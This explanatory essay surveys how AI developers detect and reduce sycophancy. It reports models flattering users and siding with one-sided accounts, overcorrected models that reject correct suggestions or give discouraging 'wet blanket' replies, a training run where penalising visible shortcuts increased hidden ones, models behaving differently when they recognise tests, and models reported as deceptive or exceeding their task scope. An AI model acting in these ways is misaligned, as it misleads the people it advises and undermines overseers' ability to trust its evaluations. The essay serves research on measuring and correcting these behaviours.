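The April scandal had already drawn attention to sycophancy, which should have made the March version easier to correct. Without the scandal, OpenAI might have taken longer to develop its tests, and GPT-5 might have been more agreeable. This supports the view that releasing a model and then repairing it works, because an obvious failure led the company to look for subtler ones. But the correction also depended partly on luck, since a slightly less sycophantic April update might have caused no outcry and given OpenAI less reason to look.

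OpenAI did make a correction, and users' ratings seem to have had little to do with it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace the company's growing understanding of the problem to the MIT study, the failed update, and reports of troubling conversations that reached it by email and online. In June, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, presented his team's work on vulnerable users to colleagues, and some responded with stories about their own relatives and friends. Press coverage added pressure. A New York Times article about people whose conversations with ChatGPT had sent them "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's brief, but no published account shows how much such coverage influenced GPT-5.

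Raine's parents sued later in August, after GPT-5 was released, so their lawsuit came too late to affect the change of default model. The lawsuits may have had more influence on later changes, including alerts for parents and an October update meant to recognise distress more reliably.

Litigation could also reveal what OpenAI knew about sycophancy, which the other channels have not established. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 what OpenAI's internal research and messages showed about this, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to examine terabytes of electronic records. Those records might show whether anyone at OpenAI measured the March version's sycophancy before restoring it, and what harm they expected from the extra months of use.

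## How developers now look for sycophancy that users do not report

OpenAI had measured GPT-4o's sycophancy by the time it replaced the model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o, presumably the March version or a lightly revised form of it. OpenAI gave both models a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and could elicit a bad reply, then scored the replies for sycophancy. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 (lower is better). During early A/B tests, OpenAI also scored a random sample of replies to real users. Sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

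The A/B tests in April measured whether users liked the replies. The new measurements were of the replies themselves, so they could detect flattery even when every user enjoyed it. OpenAI also used sycophancy scores as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5, an approach similar to the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues worked out in theory. Both uses depend on scoring sycophancy correctly, which is harder than counting thumbs-ups.

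### Changing only the user's opinion

Researchers test for sycophancy by asking a model the same question twice, once plainly and once with the user's opinion added, and seeing whether the answer changes. A wrong answer alone isn't enough evidence, because the model may not know the right one. Answers also vary a little by chance, but if they move towards the user's opinion across many questions, the opinion is almost certainly the cause.

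*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) adds a third prompt, which keeps the user's false belief but tells the model not to be sycophantic. The researchers sorted each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and tracked how it changed between prompts. This showed whether a model had become uncertain about an answer it first got right or had adopted the user's mistake.

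When the three models in the study reasoned before answering, a user's false belief was less likely to make them doubt a correct answer, but more likely to make them adopt the user's mistake when they were uncertain. A single accuracy figure would not have shown both effects.

Test results also depend on how the imaginary user talks. *Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the type of input, the perspective it takes and how certain the user claims to be had a measurable effect on sycophancy. Two tests of the same model can therefore give different results just because their users phrase things differently.

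In other tests, the model answers and then receives an objection. Yang and colleagues had a language model write the objections. If the first answer was right, the objection argued for a wrong one and cited a made-up academic paper, with an author, a journal and an abstract. If the first answer was wrong, the objection argued for the right one with equally made-up support. Researchers call abandoning a correct answer regressive sycophancy and abandoning an incorrect one progressive sycophancy.

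It is debatable how much of this is sycophancy. A model that can't look up the paper has some reason to take the citation seriously, as a person would. But a reasonable person would give up a guess more readily than something they were sure of. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* tested for this difference in 13 versions of open models from five families. When an objection named another answer, most models with training beyond pretraining gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, which looks much more like deference than weighing evidence.

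A test with a single objection can also miss what happens when a user keeps objecting. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that a chatbot may first reject an obvious falsehood, such as a flat Earth, but accept it after the user pushes back several times. The university says AI companies have made substantial changes since the study, so its results may not describe current models.

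### Comparing models with people

Paired prompts work best when a question has a known answer. For advice about a quarrel, researchers can instead compare a model's verdicts with human verdicts, as Cheng and colleagues did with advice questions and Reddit posts.

Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Pennsylvania State University, says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that language models are very sensitive to superficial changes in how people ask a question. Researchers in a separate study found models' moral judgements "fragile" because changing the pronouns, tone or other cues in the Reddit scenarios could reverse a model's advice. Calacci has also found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone uses a model, and therefore regards results from brief exchanges as "a bit of a floor".

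A developer can test for sycophancy without relying on people to judge who is right by describing the same quarrel to the model from each person's side. If the model tells each person that the other is entirely to blame, at least one reply must be wrong. The test can't show which one, and a model could pass by consistently siding with the wrong person.

Another approach is to measure how advice affects people's decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. The model was measurably sycophantic. It flattered people and offered more considerations in favour of what they were already inclined to do. Yet its advice moved people away from their initial leanings on average, which most of the experts surveyed had not predicted. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect. Sycophancy therefore made the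 advice less useful, but usually did not outweigh the information in it.

Participants also did not prefer greater sycophancy, which seems to conflict with the ratings Cheng and colleagues collected. However, Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they had treated someone badly, and the chatbot either agreed with them or condemned them. People may welcome correction more readily on other decisions. If so, ratings are most misleading in conversations about personal conflict, where developers most need another way to find sycophancy.

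### Searching ordinary conversations

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is the clearest example of such a search. The researchers started with a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, and filtering for unique users left about 639,000. An automated classifier then picked out conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job, and excluded requests for facts or general opinions. About 38,000 remained, and more than three-quarters concerned health, careers, relationships or money.

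To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the conversations. The grader judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The researchers revised the grader's instructions and checked a small number of its decisions by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share.

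Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because that topic had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. The published percentages imply about 1,100 sycophantic conversations about relationships, or roughly a third of all those in the sample.

Much of this sycophancy would have been hard for users to recognise. Claude often agreed that another person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In other conversations, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to. Both can pass for sympathetic advice, and a stranger who saw only a screenshot would not know what the other person had done.

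Anthropic examined what made relationship conversations different and found that users pushed back in 21% of them, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those with pushback and 9% of those without.

Pushback probably explains only a small part of why sycophancy is more common in conversations about relationships. The rate there was about 18 percentage points higher than for everything else. If pushback adds nine points wherever it occurs, then six more conversations with pushback in every hundred would account for only about half a point of that gap. Pushback may have a stronger effect in these conversations, but users' one-sided stories seem likely to matter more. Anthropic suggests that the two work in combination.

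The grading criteria may also inflate the effect of pushback. One criterion was whether Claude kept its position when challenged, which Claude could fail only if the user challenged it. Some of the difference between 18% and 9% may reflect this extra opportunity to fail.

### Training on the failures and replaying them

Anthropic used these findings to train its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers identified the kinds of pushback that tended to produce sycophantic replies, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and created fictional relationship conversations based on them. The model being trained wrote two replies to each conversation. A separate copy of Claude then graded the replies, without using user ratings, on how well they followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should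 behave.

The researchers tested the new model on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, taken from those that users had shared by pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They gave the new model the opening part of a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself, then had it continue. This is a hard test because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, but to avoid sycophancy it must contradict what it seems to have said already.

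Training on thumbs-ups could have reinforced sycophancy, given how users rated distorting conversations in the earlier Claude study. The replay test can instead turn a conversation that a user loved into an example of what the model should stop doing.

In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The two new models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, also improved across guidance as a whole. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure, while Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. In another, a user asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from their writing. Sonnet 4.6 flattered them, while Mythos Preview replied that it did not have enough information to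 judge.

The halved rate comes from the replay test, so it doesn't mean that sycophancy in everyday relationship conversations fell from 25% to 12.5%. Testing on conversations where older models failed can also favour a newer one. If two models were each sycophantic in 10% of conversations, but mostly in different ones, the second would look much better than the first on a test made only of the first model's failures. A fresh random sample, graded the same way, would give a fairer comparison.

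Anthropic is also cautious about crediting the new conversations for the improvement, because many things change between one model and the next, and the researchers had no otherwise identical model trained without those conversations. The improvement on subjects other than relationships could mean that the effect of the training carried over, or that some unrelated change made the models less sycophantic everywhere.

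Despite these doubts, the study is good evidence that a developer can find subtle sycophancy without waiting for users to complain, because Anthropic began with a general survey of how people seek advice. The evidence that Anthropic's training caused the improvement is weaker.

### Frankness and needless disagreement

A model can get a perfect score on many sycophancy tests by never agreeing with anyone. Researchers therefore also need to check whether it still accepts correct suggestions, which can change whether a fix looks like an improvement. In the invented example below, users are right 80% of the time.

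| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions the model accepts | 40% | 20% |
| Correct suggestions the model rejects | 5% | 15% |
| Wrong answers per 100 conversations | 12 | 16 |

The repair halves sycophancy but leaves users with more wrong answers, because users make many more correct suggestions than wrong ones. A developer who measured only the first row would conclude that the repair had worked.

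*Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) tests both whether models accept a user's wrong answers and whether they reject right ones. The researchers trained two open models to unlearn sycophantic behaviour, then asked them 1,000 sets of trivia questions in which the user suggested either a right or a wrong answer. Both models followed wrong suggestions less often than before and right ones about as often. Their accuracy without any suggestion improved slightly. So, at least on trivia, a developer can reduce a model's agreement with false claims without making it disagree with everything.

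Other researchers are more worried about the side effects of removing sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that deferring to a user is one case of revising an answer when new information appears in a conversation, which models need to do all the time. On this view, factual sycophancy means giving an unsupported claim more weight than it deserves. The researchers found a tiny set of weights that supports sycophancy in open models and could remove it, but they warn that such repairs may make models less responsive to context in general. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) raises the same concern.

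Suppose a user disputes a model's diagnosis of their car trouble and adds that they replaced the battery yesterday. The model should revise its diagnosis. If it has learned to resist objections, it might ignore the most useful fact in the conversation and still seem admirably independent.

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy was markedly lower than in Sonnet 4.6, but that what it calls "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, increased slightly. The card doesn't show that one change caused the other, but measuring both is useful because a developer that tracked only sycophancy would have missed the increase.

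### When models grade models

Automated graders can check tens of thousands of conversations, but a grader may miss the same things as the model it grades. In Anthropic's guidance study, Claude wrote the replies, graded them during training and judged how sycophantic they were. If Claude tends to rate a certain kind of one-sided sympathy as good advice, training won't remove it and the test won't count it as sycophancy, so both will seem to have worked.

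People can check a sample of the grades, as Anthropic did, but even the trained annotators who worked with Cheng and colleagues often disagreed with each other about implicit endorsement. A developer could also use a grader from another company, although the two models may have learned similar habits.

The 38% figure for spirituality shows how hard sycophancy is to grade. If someone asks whether a dream was a message from a dead parent, a grader may mark Claude down for failing to push back, while a believer might think Claude answered respectfully within their faith. There is no agreed answer to check either view against. Some of the cases were probably serious, since the earlier study of Claude conversations found Claude confirming users' beliefs that they were prophets. But the percentage partly reflects the grader's standard for how a chatbot should talk about religion.

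Training against a grader can make a problem worse if it removes only what the grader can detect. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a comparable problem in a different setting. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so reading the reasoning became a worse way to find them.

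Those shortcuts did not involve flattery, so they are an analogy for sycophancy rather than evidence about it, but they illustrate the risk of penalising sycophancy with a detector that catches only the overt kind. One safeguard is to keep a separate grader, or a group of human reviewers, whose judgements are never used in training.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity during automated behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model concluded that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice.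 The figure for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, was 36%.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The audits cover much more than sycophancy, and nobody should assume that a model which notices a test becomes less flattering. But if it does, its score will be better than the advice its users get. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, writing that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

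Sampling ordinary conversations after release largely avoids this problem, because the people in them really want advice. Replaying real conversations should also help, since they look less artificial than prompts written for a test. But sampling after release detects sycophantic replies only after users have received them.

### Whether sycophancy can stop a launch

Testing a model before release protects users only if a bad result can delay the launch. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, and in September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, attributes the decision to alignment tests in which the model fell short of the company's standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had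 more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

Sycophancy was not among the reported reasons for the decision. Deception was on OpenAI's 2025 list of behaviour problems, so the decision is evidence that the company now acts on that promise in at least some cases. It is only weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a bad sycophancy score.

The reported failures are also easier to establish than quiet approval of a bad plan, because a model that exceeds its authority usually leaves a record. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra, the version before the shelved one, by citing a test of whether a model would exceed its intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A developer can set a clear limit for such a test, whereas a limit on sycophancy depends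 on a grader's judgement of what each reply should have contained.

Anthropic also measures sycophancy before release. The alignment assessment in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers sycophancy, along with sabotage and awareness of being tested. Outsiders can use a published assessment like this to compare models, but it doesn't include the result that would have stopped the launch.

A harder test of OpenAI's promise would be a model that users prefer and that does well on every other evaluation, but that a grader finds more sycophantic than the model it would replace. OpenAI faced nearly the same choice in April 2025, although the warning came from testers' doubts rather than a grader's score, and it released the model. The reports about GPT-6.1 Astra do not describe such a choice.
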